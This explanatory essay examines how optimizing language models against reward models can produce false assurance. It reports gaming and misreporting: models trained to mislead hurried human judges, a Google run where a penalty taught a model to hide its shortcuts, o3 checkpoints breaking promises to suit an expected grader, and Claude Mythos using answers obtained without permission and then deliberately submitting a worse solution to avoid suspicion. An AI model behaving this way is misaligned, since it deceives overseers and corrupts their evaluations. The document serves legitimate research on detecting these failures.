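Some reward models have led to obvious failures. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 system that learned to write barely readable summaries that scored high on word overlap. They wanted to know whether training could also produce failures that people would miss.

Their reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly ran a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between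 judges and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts.

After training, 35 judges had three minutes to assess each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to assess each program. They didn't know which model had produced what. The judges' verdicts changed even though correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that judges approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

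| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges' accuracy fell below chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the drop. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of judges getting worse, depending on the setting. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote denser code that judges found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the wrong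 programs often passed.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The first sign was that the reading models they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that came with the original code answered B 88.5% of the time.

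The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. With only those inputs, a reward model can hardly reward correct answers, but it can reward arguments that sound good. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

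Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The proxy score rose during training as before, and this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit, since one of their training curves starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

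They also restored the missing information while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step, then removed the information again to see how much it mattered. Without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that "reward hacking" was absent from this run, meaning that accuracy didn't fall as the proxy score rose. But the proxy score rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is what the first premise describes. This run is one of the clearest flat cases available, although they present it as weakening the original finding.

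The original team defended the missing story as a deliberate choice. They argued that people with little time can't check long documents, and that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. This last point is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, though the main text doesn't discuss the restriction. The original team also pointed out that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies without the computing power for long inputs may have the same problem.

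The critics have the stronger argument about normal practice. Wen and colleagues presented their result as coming from standard training, but a competent developer would try to give a reading model the text it has to read. Their experiment is therefore little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems, though ones trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

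The evidence about the judges is stronger. The critics didn't repeat the human study, and the truncation can't explain why the judges were fooled, because they saw the full passage. However, they had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about fifteen at an ordinary reading speed. The criticism also affects the programming result less, because about two-thirds of the problem descriptions weren't truncated and the weak reward deliberately imitated what judges do.

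Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness instead of the proxy. Correctness rose in both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. If this run used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, then the shortened stories didn't make improvement impossible, and the reward model's inability to recognize a correct answer must also have contributed to the lack of improvement when the models were trained on the proxy.

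The cause was a bug, but that makes little difference to false assurance. A developer with the same bug in its training code would see the score rise, and could see hurried judges approve more answers, while the model got no better at the task. The original researchers knew that correctness was flat because they had an answer key, but even they had not noticed that their starting model nearly always answered B.

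### An accidental penalty at Google

A more recent case involves the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch cheating, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

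During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the run had begun with 100 shortcuts and their number had grown by the same 26%, the number the model left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who measured honesty by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and hiding it about four times as often.

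Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that second run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them in the first. The first run was small, and no production model came from it. Google cites the case to explain why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is still useful evidence because the misleading measure arose by accident.

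### Flat, falling and rising cases

The cases differ in what happened to true utility while the proxy score improved. Some experiments appear more than once in the table because their outcomes changed with the amount of optimization or the information available.

| True utility | Case | Measure of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Wen and colleagues, all three settings | Correct answers and programs |
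| Flat | Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, newer model without the full stories | Correct answers |
| Falling | Gao, Schulman and Hilton, after the peak | Gold reward model |
| Falling | Hsu and colleagues, large n | Correct answers |
| Falling | Google, penalized reasoning | Signs of cheating in solutions |
| Rising | Gao, Schulman and Hilton, before the peak | Gold reward model |
| Rising | Hsu and colleagues, small n | Correct answers |
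| Rising | Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, repaired setting | Correct answers |

"Flat" can only mean that the researchers found no large change. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task, and in a sample of that size, chance can easily shift measured accuracy by three points.

The flat cases resemble the earlier example of a score that contains no information about V, and heavy-tailed error did not visibly contribute to them. In the reading task, the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and in the programming task, it tested only the easiest part of the problem. The optimizer improved whatever the score did reward, such as a persuasive argument or a program that passed two simple tests. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the missing information, the same kind of training produced a real gain of more than 20 points.

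The first premise is therefore true of some trained models, but we can't tell from these cases how many. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers often chose conditions in which they expected a proxy to fail. In the two studies that followed true utility from light to heavy optimization, it usually rose at first. A developer who stops early may therefore have a better model whose score overstates the improvement.

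## How much should a high score change an evaluator's mind?

The second premise is that people interpret a higher score as progress. This can be reasonable, since a high score is usually some evidence of true utility. The strength of that evidence depends on how the score's errors behave.

Suppose an evaluator learns that an answer scored u and wants to estimate its true utility V. The evaluator starts with a prior, meaning a belief about V before seeing the score. Let the prior be normal with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that 0 is the quality of an ordinary answer from the base policy. Let the error X be independent of V and have the same distribution. An answer of quality v can score u only if the error is u − v, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of v by the probability of that error. The result is the posterior, the evaluator's belief after seeing the score:

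p(v | u) ∝ e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(u − v)²/2) ∝ e^(−(v − u/2)²)

This is a normal curve centred on u/2, and therefore

E[V | U = u] = u/2

V and X have identical distributions and add up to the score u, so by symmetry each contributes half on average. A score of 10 therefore supports an estimate of 5 for V.

*How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) applies this formula to an imaginary government programme that runs 2,000 trials of health interventions. Each trial is unbiased, meaning that if the government repeated it many times, the results would average out to the intervention's real quality. But the best estimate of an intervention's quality is only half its result, because an intervention that did well was probably both good and lucky. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of real quality, the best estimate falls to a tenth of the result. Vaeth (2025) proved that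 less precise signals also pull the estimate closer to the prior for a much wider class of symmetric distributions.

When errors are normally distributed, the evaluator discounts every score by the same fraction, so a higher score always raises the estimate of true utility, but with heavy-tailed errors a higher score may not raise it.

### Why a higher score can be weaker evidence

Now let the error follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped curve whose density is proportional to (1 + x²/3)⁻², so it falls roughly like x⁻⁴ far from the centre. If u is large, the error needed by an answer of quality v is more likely than the error needed by an answer of quality 0 by a factor of about

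(u / (u − v))⁴ ≈ 1 + 4v/u

Weighting the prior by this factor gives the posterior mean. V averages 0 and V² averages 1, so

E[V | U = u] ≈ E[V · (1 + 4V/u)] = 4/u

The estimate now shrinks as the score grows. This t distribution has a variance of 3, so the table also includes a normal error with the same variance to separate the effect of the tail from the effect of more noise.

| Score | Estimate of V, normal error (variance 1) | Estimate of V, normal error (variance 3) | Estimate of V, t error (variance 3) |
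|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With t-distributed error, no score supports an estimate much above 1.0, and a score of 5 supports no higher an estimate than a score of 2.

When errors are heavy-tailed, better answers are barely more likely than worse ones to reach an extreme score. If errors are normal with variance 1, an answer with V = 1 is about 13,000 times as likely to score 10 as an answer with V = 0. With the t error, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and for a score of 20 the ratio falls to 1.2. With the t error, the evaluator therefore learns from an extreme score that the error was huge, but very little about V.

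Statisticians developed this idea to protect their estimates from bad data. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace it to Bruno de Finetti, who observed in 1961 that an outlier can lead a light-tailed model to a poor conclusion. Dawid (1973) found conditions under which the posterior ignores an observation that lies far enough from everything else, and O'Hagan (1979) found conditions that are easier to check. For an evaluator, the impressive score is the outlier. Andrade and O'Hagan add that variance generally determines how much a source of information counts, but the thickness of the tails matters more when sources conflict.

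Even if an evaluator knows that errors are normally distributed, not knowing how large they tend to be can give the combined uncertainty a heavy tail. The t distribution, for example, is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. In one of Neyman's examples, half the trials have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and half have noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the reader can't tell which are which. As a result rises from 2 to 4, the probability that it came from a precise trial falls from about 50% to 8%, and the estimated quality falls from 0.60 to 0.53. The estimate rises again for still higher results, because the standard deviation can't exceed 3. When Neyman allowed for any amount of noise, with large amounts less likely, the estimate peaked at 0.57 for a result of 2.8 and never recovered. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in two reward models are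 therefore only partly reassuring, since an evaluator may still not know how large the errors are on optimized answers.

Economists have found similar reversals. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) proves that for any prior limited to a fixed range, some pattern of errors makes a higher signal worse news than a lower one. Rating true utility on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't rule out the problem. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) describes a related result by Lagziel and Lehrer that raising a cutoff can lower the average quality of everything above it.

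Developers usually report an average score over many answers, which can hide this effect. Suppose two models both average 3 and have the t error. One scores 3 on every answer, and its average true utility is about 1.0. The other scores 20 on 15% of its answers and 0 on the rest, and its average true utility is about 0.03. An evaluator has to discount each answer's score before averaging, which is impossible if the developer publishes only the average.

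### The optimizer's curse

Developers also tend to report the best of several results. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

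*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winning option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler, who named the curse, originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22. After a consultant spotted an error in their simulation, they raised the figure to 0.54 in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

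Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem lies in the estimate and that the choice may be good. If the errors are normal and of equal size, a developer who releases the highest-scoring of ten versions may well be releasing the best one while overestimating how good it is. With the t error, the choice can be wrong too, because an answer that scores 3 can be expected to be better than one that scores 20.

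Smith and Winkler's remedy is to calculate each option's posterior mean and choose the option with the highest one. If the prior and error model are right, the chosen option will on average be as good as its estimate, because the estimate already accounts for all the information used to choose it.

The same reasoning applies to training if training favours answers only for their scores. In that case, training doesn't change the mix of good and bad answers among those that score 10, so an evaluator who knew that mix for the base policy could still use it. Real training can break this condition by producing a new style of answer, as in extremal Goodhart.

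### Which mistakes lead to false assurance

An evaluator with the right prior and error model isn't falsely assured. The evaluator may overestimate one model's true utility and underestimate another's, but the estimates will be right on average at every score. When true utility is flat because of heavy-tailed error, this evaluator sees scores of 20 and concludes that almost nothing has improved. The second premise therefore holds only if the evaluator makes a mistake, either by having no error model, ignoring selection, or using an error model that is too optimistic.

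An evaluator with no error model treats the score as if it were true utility. The honesty laboratory does this if it reads a rise from 5 to 8 as three points of extra honesty. This mistake is probably common among people who see only a headline figure, because the figure doesn't come with a distribution of errors. The engineers who built the reward model and have seen it fail are less likely to make it.

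Selection is easy to correct for once someone thinks of it, because a fresh measurement with independent errors gives an unbiased estimate of the winner, but people do overlook it. A commenter on Gelman's post wrote that the bias surprises even statisticians who haven't met it before, and that it comes up constantly in early-stage medical research. A developer who compares ten versions can see that there were ten, but in a single training run the optimizer favours some answers over a vast number of others without recording the alternatives, so the developer may not realize that any selection took place.

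A wrong error model is probably the most likely mistake among careful evaluators, because ordinary validation can produce one even when nobody is careless. Developers normally check a reward model on typical outputs. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the base policy's answers get a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one gets a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. If experts measure the true utility of 300 answers, their sample has a 74% chance of containing none with the larger standard deviation. Nearly all the answers they check will score between −4 and 4, where half the score is almost exactly the right estimate of true utility.

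The evaluator would have good evidence for the halving rule and would be badly wrong about optimized answers:

| Score | Estimate from the halving rule | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Before training, only about one answer in 6,000 scores above 10, so the scoring mistake hardly matters, but training makes such answers common. Experts could check 3,000 answers, which would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one badly scored answer, but they would learn little from one example about how large such errors can be.

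Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that someone who keeps comparing estimates with outcomes can learn to correct a regular bias, but only for values that come up often, so rare extremes remain a problem. Demski also argues that Bayesian methods usually get their guarantees by assuming that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, which nobody can take for granted with something as complicated as human preferences. *AISC team report* adds that optimization usually moves away from the region where designers have data on true value, so designers' estimates of true value there depend heavily on what they already believed about the proxy's reliability.

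An evaluator can't tell from scores alone how much of their variance comes from error. Gelman and two colleagues proposed hierarchical models as one remedy for the optimizer's curse. These models use many results together to estimate how much the true values vary, which works well if the size of the errors is known from another source. Without that information, if a reward model's scores have a variance of 2, V could account for 1.9 of it and error for 0.1, or the other way round. With normal distributions, the scores would be distributed identically in both cases, but a score of 10 would support an estimate of 9.5 for V in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

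### Is informal scepticism enough?

Experienced evaluators might reasonably object that they don't need a formula to distrust a high score, because they have seen reward models fail and habitually mark down impressive results. Someone who thinks a score of 20 looks too good to be true has reached the conclusion the t model supports without any calculation, and is better off than someone who carefully applies the normal model.

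Knowing how much to discount a high score is difficult. An evaluator who learned from moderate scores that about half of each score reflects true utility would be nearly right at a score of 2 under either model. At a score of 20, halving gives 10, which is right for the normal error but fifty times too high for the t error. No fixed percentage discount can work for the t error, because it would always make a higher score more reassuring, and a score of 20 should reassure the evaluator less than a score of 2.

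Distrusting every extreme score can also be a mistake. If true utility instead has the t distribution and the error is normal, a score of 20 supports an estimate of 19.8. If both have the t distribution, the estimate is 10 again by symmetry, but hardly any answers with that score have a true utility near 10. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains for a similar case, the score comes almost entirely from utility or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

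Medicine may offer an example of extreme results that should be believed. A commenter on Neyman's post reports that more than 20,000 treatment effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials, each measured in units of its own statistical noise, fit a very heavy-tailed curve, and concludes that researchers should discount small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all. Researchers can estimate a trial's sampling noise from the number of patients and how much they vary. There is no equivalent formula for a reward model's errors, because most of the worrying ones come from what the model failed to learn, not from sample size.

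Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty about Smith and Winkler's remedy, asking where the required probability distributions would come from. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, observe that people may know a good deal about a prior's centre and spread but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. An evaluator of a reward model has the same problem with the error distribution. Validation on typical answers shows the centre of that distribution, and experience suggests that some discount is necessary, but the size of the discount depends on the tail, which neither has revealed. To determine that size, someone has to measure the true utility of optimized answers, including those with the highest scores.

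## Would developers notice that nothing had improved?

Measuring the true utility of optimized answers takes experts and time, so developers may not do it unless something looks wrong. Whether it does depends on how the error is distributed across the model's answers. Kwa and colleagues constructed policies that almost always match the base policy but very rarely give an answer with an enormous score. When they first posted this result, they remarked that such a policy might be impossible to distinguish from the base policy by its behavior alone.

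A reader disagreed, arguing that a model would probably have to give some of the extreme answers during training to learn this policy, and that developers could see them there. People who read only a small sample might miss them, but if a few answers score highly enough to change the whole policy, they should be trivial to catch as outliers. The reader allowed one exception, which seemed more speculative. A model that had come to pursue reward for its own sake might work out the scoring rule and give extreme answers it had never tried in training.

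The authors called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worried about future training methods that optimize better and may be too opaque for people to observe the outliers.

### What a test would pick up

Take the earlier policy that gives an answer with an error above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 outputs, which raises the average score by about 15. The chance that a test of n outputs includes at least one such answer is

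1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one extreme answer | 1% | 9.5% |
| Rise in measured average without one | none | none |
| Rise in measured average with one | at least 1,000 | at least 100 |

A developer who tests 1,000 outputs will usually see no rise in the average score, and so will have no reason to feel reassured. About one test in a hundred will show a jump of 1,000 points or more, which is too abrupt to be mistaken for steady progress. Sorting the outputs by score would put the one responsible at the top, and the median would be almost unchanged. The developer would have to test about a million outputs before the measured average settled near its real rise of 15 points.

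The original remark is right about people who read answers without looking at scores, because they would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an extreme one. If they do look at the scores, the reply is right. About 100 of every ten million answers from the trained policy would be extreme, and a computer could find them in seconds.

The less extreme policy from the same example, with errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers, would raise the measured average in an ordinary test. Among 1,000 answers, about ten would have errors that large, and the average would rise by about 15. But the median would rise by only about 0.01, and removing the ten highest scores would eliminate the whole increase.

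If the honesty laboratory's reward model gives almost every answer three extra points for sounding modest, the average and the median both rise from 5 to 8, with no outliers. The scores look the same as they would if every answer had become three points more honest. Lasting false assurance is therefore more likely to come from moderate errors in many answers than from enormous errors in a few. The cases where true utility stayed flat in trained models fit this pattern, since the optimizer made many answers more persuasive or better at passing easy tests.

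Capping scores makes this pattern more likely. If ordinary answers score 5 and no answer can score above 10, one answer in 100,000 can add at most 0.00005 to the average. To raise the average to 8, at least 60% of answers would have to score higher. A cap therefore prevents only the failure that is easy to detect, not the one that is hard to detect. It also removes information, because scores of 12 and 1,000 both become 10.

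Rare errors can still mislead people who see only an average. If a developer published the 15-point rise from the less extreme policy without a median or a distribution, a regulator could not find the ten answers behind it. The developer could easily find them from the individual scores, so this kind of false assurance lasts only if nobody with those scores checks them, or if those who check don't disclose what they find.

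Outputs that are hard to judge are a more serious difficulty. Developers can find the most extreme answer by sorting by score, but that doesn't show them whether the answer is good. A reviewer can recognize a page of gibberish, but may be unable to tell whether a long research plan with a record score is a breakthrough or an exploit of the proxy. In fields where a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a record score isn't even suspicious.

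### Asking a second judge

A moderate error in every answer won't show up in the scores, so the developer needs another measure of true utility. One option is a held-out judge, a second model that scores the answers but plays no part in training. It helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward model's:

Rise in second judge's score = gain in V + gain in shared error

In the earlier example with normal distributions, V had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, and training at β = 1 raised the score by 5 points, of which 1 was real. Suppose half of the error's variance comes from something that the reward model and the held-out judge both overrate, such as modest phrasing, and the rest is specific to the reward model. Training then raises V by 1 point, the shared error by 2 and the reward model's own error by 2, so the held-out judge's score rises by 3 points. A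 developer might conclude that an independent check had confirmed three-fifths of the gain, although only a fifth of it is real.

Language models used as judges seem to share many errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several of them whether news summaries were supported by their source articles, and compared their verdicts with human ratings. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas human raters agree only 73% of the time on this task. The models' accuracy was between 70% and 74%. Two judges with 72% accuracy and independent errors would agree about 60% of the time. To agree 89% of the time, they would have to be wrong together on about 22% of the summaries, which is about four-fifths of each judge's errors. Some of these shared errors may really be mistakes in the human ratings, but Gehrmann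 also takes the high agreement as a sign that the two models rely on similar features.

According to Gehrmann, developers commonly use automatic evaluation metrics to generate training data for reward models, and pay little attention to which metrics they use. A laboratory could also easily check its reward model against the same judge that generated its training data. A judge built differently may be a better check. On the summaries, a model trained specifically on human ratings of this kind correlated at 0.59 with the raters, compared with at most 0.50 for the general-purpose models.

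A judge that does well on accuracy tests may still be unsafe to optimize against. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that explain their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. Their accuracy on three standard benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general tasks, one copy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

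The judge behind the collapse had often chosen the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but cites that reply's bulleted list as the reason. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of the first judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20% to 40% of the second's. An optimizer trained against the first judge can learn to add bulleted lists. Lai and colleagues used a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, to help write the reference reasons and to decide whether the judges' reasons matched them, so its own very low rate of unsound reasons is hard to interpret, even though they checked its decisions against human annotators. The collapse itself doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of the reasons.

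Human experts with enough time avoid some of these problems. Wen and colleagues' models misled judges who had only a few minutes for each answer. A careful review can also be fairly small if the claimed gain is large. Suppose experts rate the honesty of 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6, so the experts could easily tell a three-point gain from none. But the 200 answers would almost certainly include none of the one-in-100,000 answers. Developers can therefore use expert samples to find the widespread errors that score logs miss, but score logs are better for finding rare ones.

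Small gains take much more work to check. If a developer reports that the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 52%, experts would have to check about 5,000 answers from each model for a real gain of that size to be two standard errors above zero. They may also be unable to judge the hardest answers, however long they have.

Developers can measure outcomes in use without a judge, such as how often customers' programs fail or how often a medical summary leaves out a diagnosis. These measurements come only after release, so they can shorten a period of false assurance but can't prevent the release. They also must differ from the training signal. OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so more thumbs-up after release would have been poor evidence that the update had worked.

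### Models that try to satisfy the grader

A second judge whose errors are entirely separate from the first's can still give false assurance if the model changes its behaviour to suit whichever judge is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what it thinks the grader will reward behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

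The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model follows the grader, it should break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a stated preference as a test.

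They applied the method to two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in how often the model kept its promise, depending on which reward it expected, grew from 16 percentage points to 78. If an honesty test led the late checkpoint to expect a reward for honesty, an evaluator might see it keep its promise about 91% of the time. The evaluator would judge those answers correctly but would be wrong to conclude that the model is honest, because it could break the same promise 87% of the time when it expected a different reward. A better judge wouldn't help, because the answers on the test are honest.

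These checkpoints came from a training run for capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The promise-breaking result comes from a single task. But on 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on neutral matters of style, although the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. On average, the original shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86.

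Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from other models. Saved copies of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in its training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In one scenario that the researchers designed to put the grader and the user in conflict, GPT-5.5 recognized that it was being tested and submitted the code the user would want.

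Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that does this won't produce the outlier that a developer is looking for. This makes the reader's exception, a model that pursues reward and works out the scoring rule, less speculative than it seemed, although these cases don't show a model producing enormous scores that it never encountered in training.

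### How schools found inflated scores

Schools have had the same problem for decades, and education researchers have measured it. Many US states reward or penalize schools based on pupils' state test scores, which gives teachers a reason to raise scores whether or not pupils learn more. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized tests, that what a widely used test measures tends to become the real aim of teaching.

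Koretz describes two ways this inflates scores. Reallocation means spending more time on topics the test emphasizes and less on others that matter just as much. Pupils improve at the tested topics, but their total score overstates how well they know the subject. Coaching means teaching incidental features of the questions. One preparation book, for example, advised pupils to memorize the whole-number triangles that usually appear in questions on Pythagoras' theorem, such as 3:4:5. A pupil who does so can answer these questions without understanding the theorem. An AI system trained against a reward model could improve its score in either way.

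To detect inflation, researchers compare the state test with an audit test, which covers similar material but has little or no reward attached. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on both. The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) followed the same principle and judged incentive programmes by outcomes other than the tests that carried the incentives.

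Kentucky's state test was supposed to measure much the same skills as NAEP. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron asked how much of the improvement in state test scores was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test but stayed nearly flat on NAEP, falling slightly, according to Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*. Koretz concluded that the gains on the state test were "bogus".

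Pupils in Texas improved on both the state test and NAEP, a national test, but much more on the state test. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) measured gains in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' NAEP reading scores rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. Gains on the state test were roughly two to three times as large, ranging from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that improved most. The gap between white and minority pupils also shrank substantially on the state test, which Texas officials publicly celebrated, but it grew slightly on NAEP.

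Klein and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but thought narrow test preparation was plausible. Texas published each year's questions, and the next year's were very similar. Teachers also gave the state test to their own pupils. Scores on two tests can also diverge for innocent reasons, such as one test being closer to the state's curriculum.

A smaller part of the same study covered about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test, but the correlation between the schools' average scores was only 0.02. The three tests that weren't part of the state programme had school-level correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. Twenty schools from one area are too few for a general conclusion, but a reward model could similarly be fairly good at ranking one model's answers while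 its average score was useless for comparing two models. A developer who validated it only on pairs of answers from the same model wouldn't detect this problem.

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the most recent national estimate. It compares changes in state and NAEP scores over two-year periods since 2015, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.041 standard deviations per period, while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. The gap of about 0.05 is consistent with score inflation, but also with schools teaching more of what the state tests cover.

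That gap is also about as large as NAEP's typical error in measuring a two-year change in one state (0.046). An audit of a single state could easily miss it, and the researchers found it only by pooling 327 comparisons. But once they knew how the two tests were related, they could use state scores to estimate the change in NAEP scores with a typical error of only 0.025. An inflated score can therefore still be useful once someone has measured the inflation, as long as the relationship between the two tests stays the same.

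A check made before people start competing for a score can't replace an audit. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, conclude that evidence about a test gathered when little depends on the results can't justify using the test to hold schools accountable. Validating a reward model on ordinary answers before using it in training has the same weakness.

People inside the schools often knew that the gains were doubtful. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. But Cech reports Koretz as saying that state officials had often turned down outside researchers' requests to study whether state scores were inflated. Koretz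 proposed that federal law should require independent evaluations.

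## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Education researchers could compare a state test with a national test they trusted, but evaluators of AI systems seldom have a trusted test for comparison. They rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), researchers have properly validated few benchmarks, if any.

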